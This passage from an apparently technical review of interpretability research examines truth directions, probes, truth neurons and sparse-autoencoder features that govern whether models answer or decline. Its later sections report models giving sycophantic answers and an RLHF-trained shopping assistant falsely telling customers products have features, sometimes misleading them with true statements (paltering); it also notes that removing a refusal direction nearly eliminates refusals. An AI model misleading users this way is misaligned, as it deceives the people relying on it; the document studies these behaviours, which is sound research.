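$$\frac{4(1)(1)+0.01(3)(-3)}{4(1)^2+0.01(3)^2}=\frac{3.91}{4.09}\approx0.96$$

This equals the correlation between the two columns of scores in the table. In general, the Mahalanobis cosine of two probes is the correlation between the scores they give to the test data.

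For each pair of data sets, Ying's team measured the Mahalanobis similarity between a probe trained on one set and a probe trained on the other, using the covariance of the set on which they tested the first probe. A linear fit on this similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2$ = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Ying's team suggests that Azizian and colleagues found only a moderate correlation because they used ordinary cosine similarity.

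Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later proved why the relation is so close. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If the groups are equally large and the scores in each follow a bell curve, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)\qquad \cos_\Sigma\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

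where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula assumes that the comparison probe separates the test data very well. When $s$ is 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity is 0.45. When $s$ is 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten out as $s$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The relation also held in two smaller models and for tasks unrelated to truth, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every condition. It was weaker for difference-of-means probes, at 0.79.

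The proof makes the 98% less informative about truth than it first appears. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses the geometry to explain which probes transfer, but the similarity and the AUROC both measure how well a probe separates the test data, so knowing one amounts to knowing the other, whatever the model represents. Computing the similarity also requires training a probe on labelled examples of the test type, so a developer can't use it to predict performance on a kind of lie for which there are no labelled examples.

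Two probes can have a cosine similarity near zero and still make the same judgements, which weakens the argument from perpendicular directions. But many of Azizian and colleagues' probes failed on new tasks, and a better measure of similarity describes those failures without removing them.

### Erasing general directions to find specific ones

A probe trained on one type of truth may combine general and specific signals, so its success or failure elsewhere doesn't show which signals exist. To separate them, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues built on a method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a probe, deletes the part of every activation that lies along the probe's direction, then trains a new probe on what is left. If $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion is

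$$x'=x-(v^\top x)v$$

Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is high for anything true or honest, the second only for true facts, and the third only for honest answers to users. In the first stage, a probe trained on all the data learns the direction (1, 0, 0), and deleting that direction turns (2, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0). In the second stage, a probe trained only on facts learns (0, 1, 0), which is useless for detecting sycophancy, and a probe trained only on answers to users learns (0, 0, 1).

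In the real model, the researchers repeated the first stage to find several perpendicular general directions. They then removed directions shared by some of the types before looking for specific ones. The first general direction classified logical statements with 85% accuracy and the insider-trading cases with 100%. The specific directions did well on their own type, but most were near chance on the others.

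They looked for directions of intermediate generality with another erasure method, LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use to classify one type while changing the activations as little as possible. After they erased one type, a new probe trained on another type still worked on its own data and transferred to some of the remaining types but not others. This pattern suggests signals shared by some types but not all, because erasing a single signal common to every type would have ruined all the probes, while erasing one type wouldn't have affected transfer between the others if they shared nothing. In a simple model fitted to these results, most of the shared signal came from directions common to between three and six of the data sets.

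These experiments are good evidence that several directions, some more general than others, carry information about the labels, but it is less clear that all of them are about truth. A direction that works on only one data set could reflect how Gemini words false claims about fictional characters. The signals that remained after Bürger and colleagues removed their two truth directions could also reflect something other than truth. Ying's team define a truth direction by what it encodes, whether or not the model uses it, so such by-products could count as truth directions under their definition.

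### Steering along general and specific directions

To find out which directions influence the model's answers, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 15 and tested it on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same kind, such as the name of another person, and measured the gap

$$\log P(a^+\mid q)-\log P(a^-\mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question. Steering along the specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. If the correct answer was originally 20 times as likely as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 makes it 21 times as likely, and a change of −0.07 makes it 18.6 times as likely. The effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, for questions on which the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. They were minimal where it had favoured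 the wrong one, so steering mostly adjusted the model's confidence in things it already knew.

The useful specific directions mainly lowered the probability of the wrong answer. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but raised the wrong answer's more.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence the output. That would explain why the general direction can detect falsehoods without being good for steering, but not why steering with it did harm. Suppose it were an equal mixture of four perpendicular directions that each widened the gap by 0.05. A mixture of the same length as one of them contains half of each, so if the effects simply added up, it would widen the gap by 4 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.10, twice as much as any one of them.

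The way the researchers found the directions also creates a difficulty. They deleted the general direction from the activations before looking for specific ones, so every specific direction they steered with is perpendicular to the general one. The general direction can't be a sum of those. It could be a sum of other specific directions that the first stage deleted along with it, but we can't tell from the steering results what those directions do.

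The sycophancy data is a more likely cause of the harm. The researchers trained the general direction on sycophantic and honest answers as well as on facts, and the sycophancy-specific direction did even more damage than the general one. They note that the general direction mixes sycophancy and factual accuracy, while the test contains only factual questions. One could check this explanation by extracting a general direction from the same data without the sycophantic lies. If that direction widened the gap, the original result would be due more to the choice of training data than to a problem with general directions as a whole.

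Effects this small can't support strong conclusions. The researchers call them modest, and a push in an arbitrary direction might also shift the gap by a few hundredths. Testing random directions of the same length would provide a baseline. Marks and Tegmark's steering reversed many of their models' verdicts, but the models had to choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE". A direction might strongly affect that choice but have very little effect on which name the model gives when asked who invented something.

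### The same truth direction in base and post-trained models

Post-training rewards a model for things other than matching text, so it could preserve a truth direction, change it or leave it unused. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the finished Instruct version and with a version that had only been fine-tuned on examples. They computed difference-of-means directions on five sets of simple true and false statements and tested them on a sixth. The table gives the results for the Instruct model with its own direction and with the base model's.

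| Test set | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base probe | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

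In the steering columns, 0 means the intervention did nothing and 1 means the model gave the opposite verdict with certainty. The base model's direction worked about as well as the Instruct model's own in both tests. Du and colleagues got similar results with Mistral-7B, and the directions from the different Llama versions had high cosine similarity.

The base model's probe was less accurate on the base model itself, where it classified 81.06% of the city statements correctly. Post-training may have made the separation along this direction cleaner, or only shifted the scores to a better position relative to the probe's threshold. AUROC scores would distinguish the two explanations.

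Du and colleagues also patched activations from one version of the model into the other. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but patching in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

For contrast, they studied refusal directions, computed by comparing activations for harmful and harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction lowered this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request they tried, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%.

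The contrast has exceptions. Adding the base model's direction to the version that had only been fine-tuned made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base model's direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, compared with 4% when the chat model's own direction was removed. That looks like a partial success, although Du and colleagues describe the transfer in Qwen as unsuccessful.

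The difference between truth and refusal makes sense given what each stage of training rewards. A truth signal can help a base model predict text, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks, but refusing requests is much less useful for that. The base version of Llama refused only 21% of harmful requests. Developers then reward refusal in post-training, which gives the model a new use for a refusal signal.

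The truth direction's survival doesn't show that post-training rewarded it. Laubrock (2026) provides better evidence in *Represented but misread*. He tested six base models and their post-trained versions on statements with and without "not". Probes could decode truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected that. By the middle layers, the correction was located at the positions after the statement, where a model computes its reply. Post-training apparently favoured a better connection between the existing truth signal and the answer. If so, part of the signal's modern-history function in these models is to inform verdicts about statements, whatever it did for the base model.

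### Sycophantic answers after post-training

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues also compared base and chat models, and concluded that post-training reorganises the geometry of truth. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 in the chat version of Llama-70B and 0.59 in the chat version of Llama-8B.

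This finding and that of Du and colleagues can both be correct, because the two studies test different things. Du and colleagues trained a probe on one version of a model and tested it on another, using plain statements both times. Ying's team trained and tested within the same version but changed the kind of falsehood. Suppose that truth in plain statements shifts the activation along (1, 0) in both versions, while the difference between honest and sycophantic answers lies along (0.6, 0.8) in the base model and (0.2, 0.98) in the chat model. A plain-truth probe from the base model then works well on plain statements in the chat model, but its direction captures only 0.2 of the difference between honest and sycophantic answers there, compared with 0.6 in the base model.

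If the direction for plain statements stays the same, as Du and colleagues found, the change is probably in the activations for sycophantic answers. One could test this by applying the base model's plain-truth probe to the chat model's sycophantic answers. An AUROC near 0.6 would support this explanation. If it stayed near 0.74, the probe's direction must have changed, perhaps because Ying's team used logistic regression and Du and colleagues used differences of means, and the two methods react differently to changes in the data.

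The size of the shift is uncertain. In two Qwen models it appeared only with stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. The base and chat versions may also have been tested on different questions, because the sycophantic set consists of a model's own answers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) attributes the low scores in chat models to differences in prompt format and to overfitted probes. It reports an AUROC of 0.83 in a Gemma model after controlling for format and restricting the probe to a shared subspace.

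Ying's team averaged activations over the model's reply, so their probe scores don't show what the model represented before it began to answer. A chat model could represent the right answer while reading the question, just as its base model does, and then write a reply whose activations mostly reflect the user's opinion. A probe on the reply would then do worse after post-training even if the model had lost no information about the truth. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that post-training amplified the components of Llama-3.1-8B that carry a stated opinion and left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged, which fits this account.

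Ying's team suggest that the new geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison can't establish this, because rewarding agreement could have changed both the geometry and the behaviour. It also isn't obvious that a greater distance between sycophantic answers and other kinds of falsehood would make a model more willing to agree. To support a causal claim, researchers would have to move the chat model's activations for sycophantic answers back towards their position in the base model and see whether the chat model gave in to users less often.

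## Neurons and features that govern whether a model answers truthfully or declines

A truth direction can combine thousands of numbers, so finding one doesn't show which parts of the network produce it or respond to it. Some researchers have tried to work out what much smaller parts do. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for single neurons that lead a model to choose true answers. Other groups split activations into learned features and found some that affect whether a chat model attempts a question about a person or says it doesn't know.

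### Dividing credit among neurons

Li and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution with integrated gradients. The method moves the neurons in small steps from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how much each neuron changes the output $f$ along the way. If neuron $i$ has the value $n_i$ and the baseline $n_i^0$, its attribution is

$$\text{Attr}_i=(n_i-n_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(n^0+\alpha(n-n^0)\right)}{\partial n_i}\,d\alpha$$

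Suppose the output depends on two neurons through $f(a,b)=ab+a$, with baselines of 0 and actual values of $a=2$ and $b=3$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baselines to the actual values, the neurons are at $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $b+1$, or $3\alpha+1$, which averages 2.5, so $a$'s attribution is 2 × 2.5 = 5. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $a$, or $2\alpha$, which averages 1, so $b$'s attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. The attributions add up to the whole change in output, from 0 to 8. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and the 20 steps that Li and colleagues used give attributions of 5.15 and 3.15.

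An attribution doesn't predict the effect of removing the neuron. Setting $a$ to 0 lowers the output by 8, and setting $b$ to 0 lowers it by 6. Li and colleagues therefore used attributions to choose neurons, then suppressed those neurons to test them.

They chose the neurons using TruthfulQA questions that the model answered correctly. Each question offered one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order. For each neuron, they calculated its attribution for the probability of the right letter and subtracted its attribution for the probability of the wrong letter. To qualify, a neuron had to exceed a set percentage of the highest score on at least 40% of the questions, and its average difference had to be significantly above zero. They selected neurons on one half of the data and ran the significance tests on the other half.

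The table shows accuracy before and after the chosen neurons were set to zero. Guessing would give 50% on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions), which both offered two answers per question, and 25% on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Neurons suppressed | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7% → 58.6% | 63.5% → 62.9% | 62.1% → 62.7% |
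| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6% → 49.9% | 58.6% → 55.2% | 51.9% → 44.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8% → 49.4% | 60.1% → 59.5% | 50.8% → 28.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2% → 43.3% | 70.2% → 62.4% | 61.3% → 53.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1% → 50.0% | 63.4% → 52.1% | 45.2% → 44.7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9% → 49.4% | 59.1% → 49.9% | 58.7% → 55.7% |

Suppressing the same number of random neurons changed TruthfulQA accuracy by less than one percentage point. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li and colleagues adjusted the score threshold for each model, to final values between 1% and 25%, until suppression made a noticeable difference and the model could still follow instructions. The method therefore required some drop on TruthfulQA, and the random neurons were not tuned this way.

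The effect carried over unevenly to the other two benchmarks, which are a fairer test. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell in all six models, but by less than one point in two of them. Li and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode truthfulness in general.

### Truth or the ability to pick an option?

The experiments did not separately test general ability, such as grammar or the prediction of ordinary text. The results for OLMo-2-7B suggest that such a test was needed. The model scored at about chance on TruthfulQA even before suppression, so its accuracy there could not fall much. On MMLU, the same suppression cut its accuracy from 51% almost to chance. Damage to the ability to answer four-option questions would explain this drop better than the loss of a truth mechanism.

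All three benchmarks also ask the model to answer with a letter. Suppose a neuron helps the model match its preferred answer to the corresponding letter. Whenever the model knows the answer, this neuron raises the probability of the right letter and lowers that of the wrong one. Because the selection used only questions that the model got right, the neuron would qualify as a truth neuron. Randomising the order of the answers removes neurons that favour "A", but not this kind. One could test for it by asking the model for the letter of the longer answer. If suppressing the neurons also made the model worse at this task, their causal role would be in choosing options, whether or not the task depended on truth.

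Suppressing 37 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its TruthfulQA score to 43%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. This is the best evidence that suppression has a more specific effect than removing the model's ability to choose between answers. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are often popular misconceptions, so the neurons may have been helping the model avoid them. The score could also have dropped because some replies were no longer valid answer letters.

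### Splitting activations into features

Single neurons are awkward units for this purpose because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give the usual explanation, which is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover the concepts. It learns to rebuild each activation $x$ from a long list of features, almost all of which are zero for any given input:

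$$\hat x=\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j+b$$

Here $d_j$ is the fixed direction of feature $j$, $a_j(x)$ is the feature's value on this input and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the error in $\hat x$ and the number of features with non-zero values. For example, suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, and also 5 times the third. Both versions rebuild it perfectly, but the one-feature version has a lower penalty.

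The autoencoder needs no labels, so *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats it as a set of linear probes without known labels. Researchers name a feature afterwards by reading the passages where its value is highest.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to test whether models represent the limits of their own knowledge. They asked the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They looked for features that were active at the last token of known names but not of unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four categories.

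In Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the best feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Researchers tested the features on the chat version of the model, with questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction, at about twice the length of the activation, made the model decline almost every question, and also one about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. When the researchers edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-name direction, the model declined far fewer questions. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

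The features also affect recall. Some attention heads move facts about a name to the position where the model answers, and these heads attend more to known names. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced that attention, even for known names. A chat model steered this way may therefore decline partly because it can't retrieve the answer.

### A default tendency to decline

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features of this kind interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features approximate the feed-forward layers, and used it to estimate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers others. They then checked the main connections by changing features in the original model.

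Without the usual markers for user and assistant, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asks the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference in four steps:

1. The format of a conversation activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
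3. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features inhibit both groups.
4. Meanwhile, the word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport. The model names one if the tendency to decline is weak enough.

When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening these features in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Contrary to what the explanation implies, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Interesting effects also required large changes relative to the features' original values. The researchers take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism, and they note that their method gives satisfying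 insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It said it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline.

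A made-up formula shows how this happens. Suppose the model's tendency to decline is $3-4k$, where $k$ is the name's familiarity from 0 to 1, and the model declines when this tendency is above 1. For Batkin, $k=0$ gives 3, so the model declines. For Jordan, $k=1$ gives −1, so it answers. For Karpathy, $k=0.6$ gives 0.6, so it also answers, but lowering his familiarity to 0.4 raises the tendency to 1.4 and the model declines. The formula doesn't account for whether the model can recall one of his papers.

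### "I know this" and "this is true"

A known-name feature is active at the end of the name, before any claim about the person appears. It therefore has the same value in "Michael Jordan plays basketball" and "Michael Jordan plays chess", and can't be used to distinguish the true statement from the false one. It can still predict whether a model's own answers will be correct, since models make fewer mistakes about familiar subjects. A probe trained on those answers could score well by tracking familiarity. Comparing true and false statements about the same person would control for this.

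Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. They compared feature values just before a Gemma chat model's right and wrong answers. The best feature predicted which answers would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements such as that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The feature seems to represent missing information, so even a true report that something is unknown would activate it.

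The mistake about Karpathy therefore doesn't imply that Haiku represented its answer as false and gave it anyway. By Ren and colleagues' test, the mistake would be honest if Haiku consistently named the same paper under neutral questioning. If its answers varied, Haiku would have no belief about which paper was correct.

### Steering within the natural range

All of these interventions used large changes, which may produce effects that never occur in ordinary use. Because of this concern, Che and Li (2026) re-examined the Gemma 2 2B features in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* and reproduced the main findings. On new names, the known-name feature separated known from unknown with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-name feature did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Strong steering with the unknown-name feature raised the chat model's refusal rate on questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%.

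They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high value within its natural range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to the far higher value that the original steering reaches raised them by 12 points.

They also matched questions about known names with questions about unknown ones, copied a feature's value from one question to the other, and measured how much of the natural difference in refusals this carried over. For comparison, they repeated the test with difference-of-means directions for familiarity.

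| What they copied | Into known-name questions: share of the difference added | Into unknown-name questions: share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's unknown-name feature | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma's known-name feature | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma's familiarity direction | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B's familiarity direction | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The margins of error for both features include zero. The test can detect larger effects, since a set of 147 features for singular and plural verbs in a small Pythia model scored about 0.95 in both directions. The familiarity directions also did better than the single features, so information about familiarity probably affects refusals but is spread over more than one feature.

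In Llama, making a known name look unfamiliar produced nearly the usual rate of refusals, but making an unknown name look familiar hardly reduced them. Backup components may have preserved the tendency to decline, or the model may have already passed the information to other positions or layers.

For the same reason, Che and Li's results don't refute the weight-editing experiment, which removed the unknown-name direction from the whole network. In their control experiment, removing a different refusal direction at one token lowered refusals by about 5 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. But removing a direction everywhere also deletes anything else the model represents along it, so we can't attribute the whole fall in refusals after weight editing to name recognition.

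Other work from 2026 also separates what activates a feature from what the feature does. According to Che and Li, Galeone and colleagues found that detecting invented names and steering refusals can involve different directions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tested features whose most activating passages were disclaimers about being an AI. Steering these features produced a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. Steering along feature directions also damaged performance on unrelated tasks, while random changes of the same size did not. A result that beats a random control, as the truth neuron result did, therefore doesn't rule out general damage.

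### An old mechanism with a new job

Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained only on the base model, yet the features' directions changed how often the chat model declined to answer. They suggest that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism. Pretraining does little to reward a base model for telling a user that it doesn't know, but the model can use familiarity with a name to predict text. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it should put most of its probability on basketball. If the name is Michael Batkin, spreading the probability over several sports gives a better prediction. Gemma 2's developers then included training examples that encourage the model to decline when it might otherwise invent an answer, which would reward a connection between unfamiliar names and refusals. On the modern-history account of function, informing refusals would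 then be part of the mechanism's function.

The account fits a pattern that Lindsey and colleagues found for harmful requests. Haiku has features for particular dangers, which are active mostly on ordinary text. These activate more general "harmful request" features, which appear mainly in conversations. Dictionaries of features learned from pre-training text alone contained very few refusal features. The model may therefore have learned to recognise particular dangers during pre-training and to connect them to refusal during post-training. This would help explain why Du and colleagues found that truth directions survived post-training better than refusal directions did.

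The evidence that post-training reuses the base model's directions for name familiarity is still indirect. Strong steering along a base-model direction can influence the chat model even if post-training never used that direction. A better test would be to remove the familiarity directions from a base model and then train it to decline questions it can't answer. If post-training normally reuses them, the altered model should need more examples to learn this, or should learn to rely on other cues.

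Fine-tuning can also make existing knowledge harder to use without erasing it. *MoRFI* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on facts that were new to them. Steering single features restored some correct answers, and 72–87% of these were answers the same model could give when fine-tuned only on known facts.

Models also differ in what makes them decline. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, including some about events after its training data ended. The model declined 147, all about those later events. It declined none of the obscure questions about earlier events, although it got two thirds of them wrong. Kazei found no distinct feature for wrong answers, which looked like ordinary attempts with a fact missing. Qwen3-1.7B therefore seems to answer by default, unlike Haiku, which declines by default.

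Pushing Qwen's activations along a refusal direction made most wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third continued as refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. The refusal direction apparently controls how a reply begins without adding or removing the knowledge needed to answer.

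Nearly all the questions about later events mentioned a year, so Qwen may have learned to decline when it sees a recent date. However, a probe on its activations predicted refusals 7.4 percentage points better than the best classifier that used only features of the question, which suggests that cues in the question don't fully explain the refusals. But if post-training mainly rewarded Qwen for declining questions about recent events, the mechanism's modern-history function would be to detect such questions, even though a successful refusal would look the same as one based on recognising ignorance.

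## Training for user satisfaction: reports that come apart from beliefs

Post-training can teach a model to decline when it lacks information, but it can also reward the model for answering anyway. A shopping assistant that admits it doesn't know whether a television plays 3D films may get a lower rating than one that says yes. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models after training on ratings of this kind. It concludes that the training had weakened the models' tendency to report the facts more than it had confused them about the facts. If that is right, a truth-tracking mechanism can survive training but lose much of its influence on what the model tells users.

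### A shopping assistant rewarded for satisfied customers

In each test conversation, a customer chooses among three products and needs one with a particular feature, ideally at the lowest price. The assistant's prompt lists eight features for each product, some marked "not specified", and the customer can't see this list. In one conversation, the customer wants a television that plays 3D films. Two of the televisions do, at $1,807 and $1,475, and the list doesn't specify whether the third, at $953, does.

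The trained models came from earlier work by the same group. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer. It compared conversations with two stores' chatbots and picked the store with the more satisfactory service, without learning whether the product it wanted had the feature. On ten scenarios that people also judged, its choice matched the human majority every time. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b on 10,000 such comparisons. Afterwards, Llama-3-8b told the customer that all three televisions could play 3D films, and the customer chose the one for $953.

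For the later study, the researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and wrote three versions of the assistant's list, with the feature present, unknown or absent. Another language model then classified what the assistant said about the feature. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF.

| The assistant's list | Reply: present | Reply: uncertain | Reply: absent |
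|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Its false claims that an absent feature was present rose from 18.8% to 70.9%.

Liang and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure how closely the replies followed the list. It is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, and it fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training. They describe the trained model as largely indifferent to the truth, but its replies still depended somewhat on the facts. It said a feature was absent in 26% of cases where the feature was absent and in 1% of cases where it was present.

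### Frankfurt on lying and bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. DeVilling (2025) explains in *The Polite Liar* that a liar has to keep track of what she takes to be true in order to conceal it, while a bullshitter doesn't, because whether what he says is true is irrelevant to what he wants to achieve. The two may say the same false sentence, and a bullshitter may also say something true by luck.

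DeVilling argues that RLHF builds this indifference into language models, because the reward depends on how people receive an answer, not on whether the evidence supports it. This is a better description of the reward than of the model. A model trained on customer satisfaction could still follow the facts closely in order to know which ones to leave out, as a salesman on commission might.

Philosophers disagree about whether this matters for calling a model's text "bullshit". According to *Output first* (2026), the best-known account of bullshit in language models is by Hicks, Humphries and Slater and looks at the process that produces the text, while Gunkel and Coghlan would look only at the output. Understanding what a truth signal does requires looking at the process, because an indifferent model and a lying one could write the same reply.

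### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues propose a score for indifference that compares a model's claims with its beliefs instead of with the facts. For each statement, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to its being true, and let $y$ be 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI}=1-|r|\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

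where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs behind the "true" and "false" claims, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of "true" claims. The quantity $r$ is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a model's beliefs about four features are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which have a standard deviation of 0.354. If it claims yes for the first two and no for the last two, its beliefs average 0.85 for the yeses and 0.15 for the noes, and half the claims are yes. The correlation between beliefs and claims is 0.7/0.354 × 0.5, or 0.99, so the index is 0.01. The table shows the results when the same model makes other claims.

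| Claims | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | Undefined | Undefined |

A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes gets the same low score as an honest one, which fits Frankfurt's view that a liar is not indifferent to the truth. The two differ in the sign of the correlation between claims and beliefs. A model that is honestly mistaken also scores low, because the index compares its claims with its beliefs, not with the facts.

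The index is undefined for a model that always says yes. Such a model never claims that anything is false, so there is nothing to average for $\mu_0$, and the correlation becomes zero divided by zero. This is a serious gap because a salesman who says yes to everything is a clear example of a bullshitter, and rewarding satisfaction pushes a model toward the same behavior.

After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model had become more indifferent to the truth.

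### Indifference or a lower threshold?

The four-feature example suggests another explanation. A model can look indifferent to its beliefs because it needs less evidence before it says yes. The model that claims yes, yes, yes, no still follows its beliefs, since it never says yes to one feature and no to another that it finds more likely. It may say yes whenever its belief is above 0.15, while the honest model's threshold was 0.5. Yet the index rises from 0.01 to 0.35, a larger rise than Liang and colleagues measured.

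One can check this against the results for Llama-3-8b by assuming that the model has an internal score for each feature and claims the feature is present when the score passes a threshold. If the scores for present, unknown and absent features follow bell curves of equal width, the model's claims before RLHF imply that the average scores for present and absent features are 2.3 standard deviations apart. After RLHF, the model claimed 67.9% of absent features. If RLHF produced this rate only by lowering the threshold, without changing the scores, the model should also have claimed 99.7% of present features and 80% of unknown ones. It actually claimed 97.8% and 84.5%.

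So a lower threshold alone could account for most of the change, though the model perhaps also lost some sensitivity to the facts. This estimate assumes bell curves, and when nearly every reply is positive, a few errors by the judging model could hide a larger loss of sensitivity. Still, given this result, "indifferent" seems too strong. Liang and colleagues' measurements of the model's beliefs also support this, because positive claims increased most where the model's belief in the feature was low.

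The misleading replies are harder to interpret. The researchers used a language model to detect paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, and found much more of it after RLHF. In one conversation, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the listed products had one, but the list didn't specify the filter type for the third, which was the cheapest. The trained model recommended the third product, saying it "may" meet the requirement, then praised it for being corded and bagless. The model may have used the gap in the list to decide how to phrase its pitch, or it may have a general habit of vague praise. The labels can't show which, because human raters asked to identify paltering hardly agreed with each other.

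### Does the model still know?

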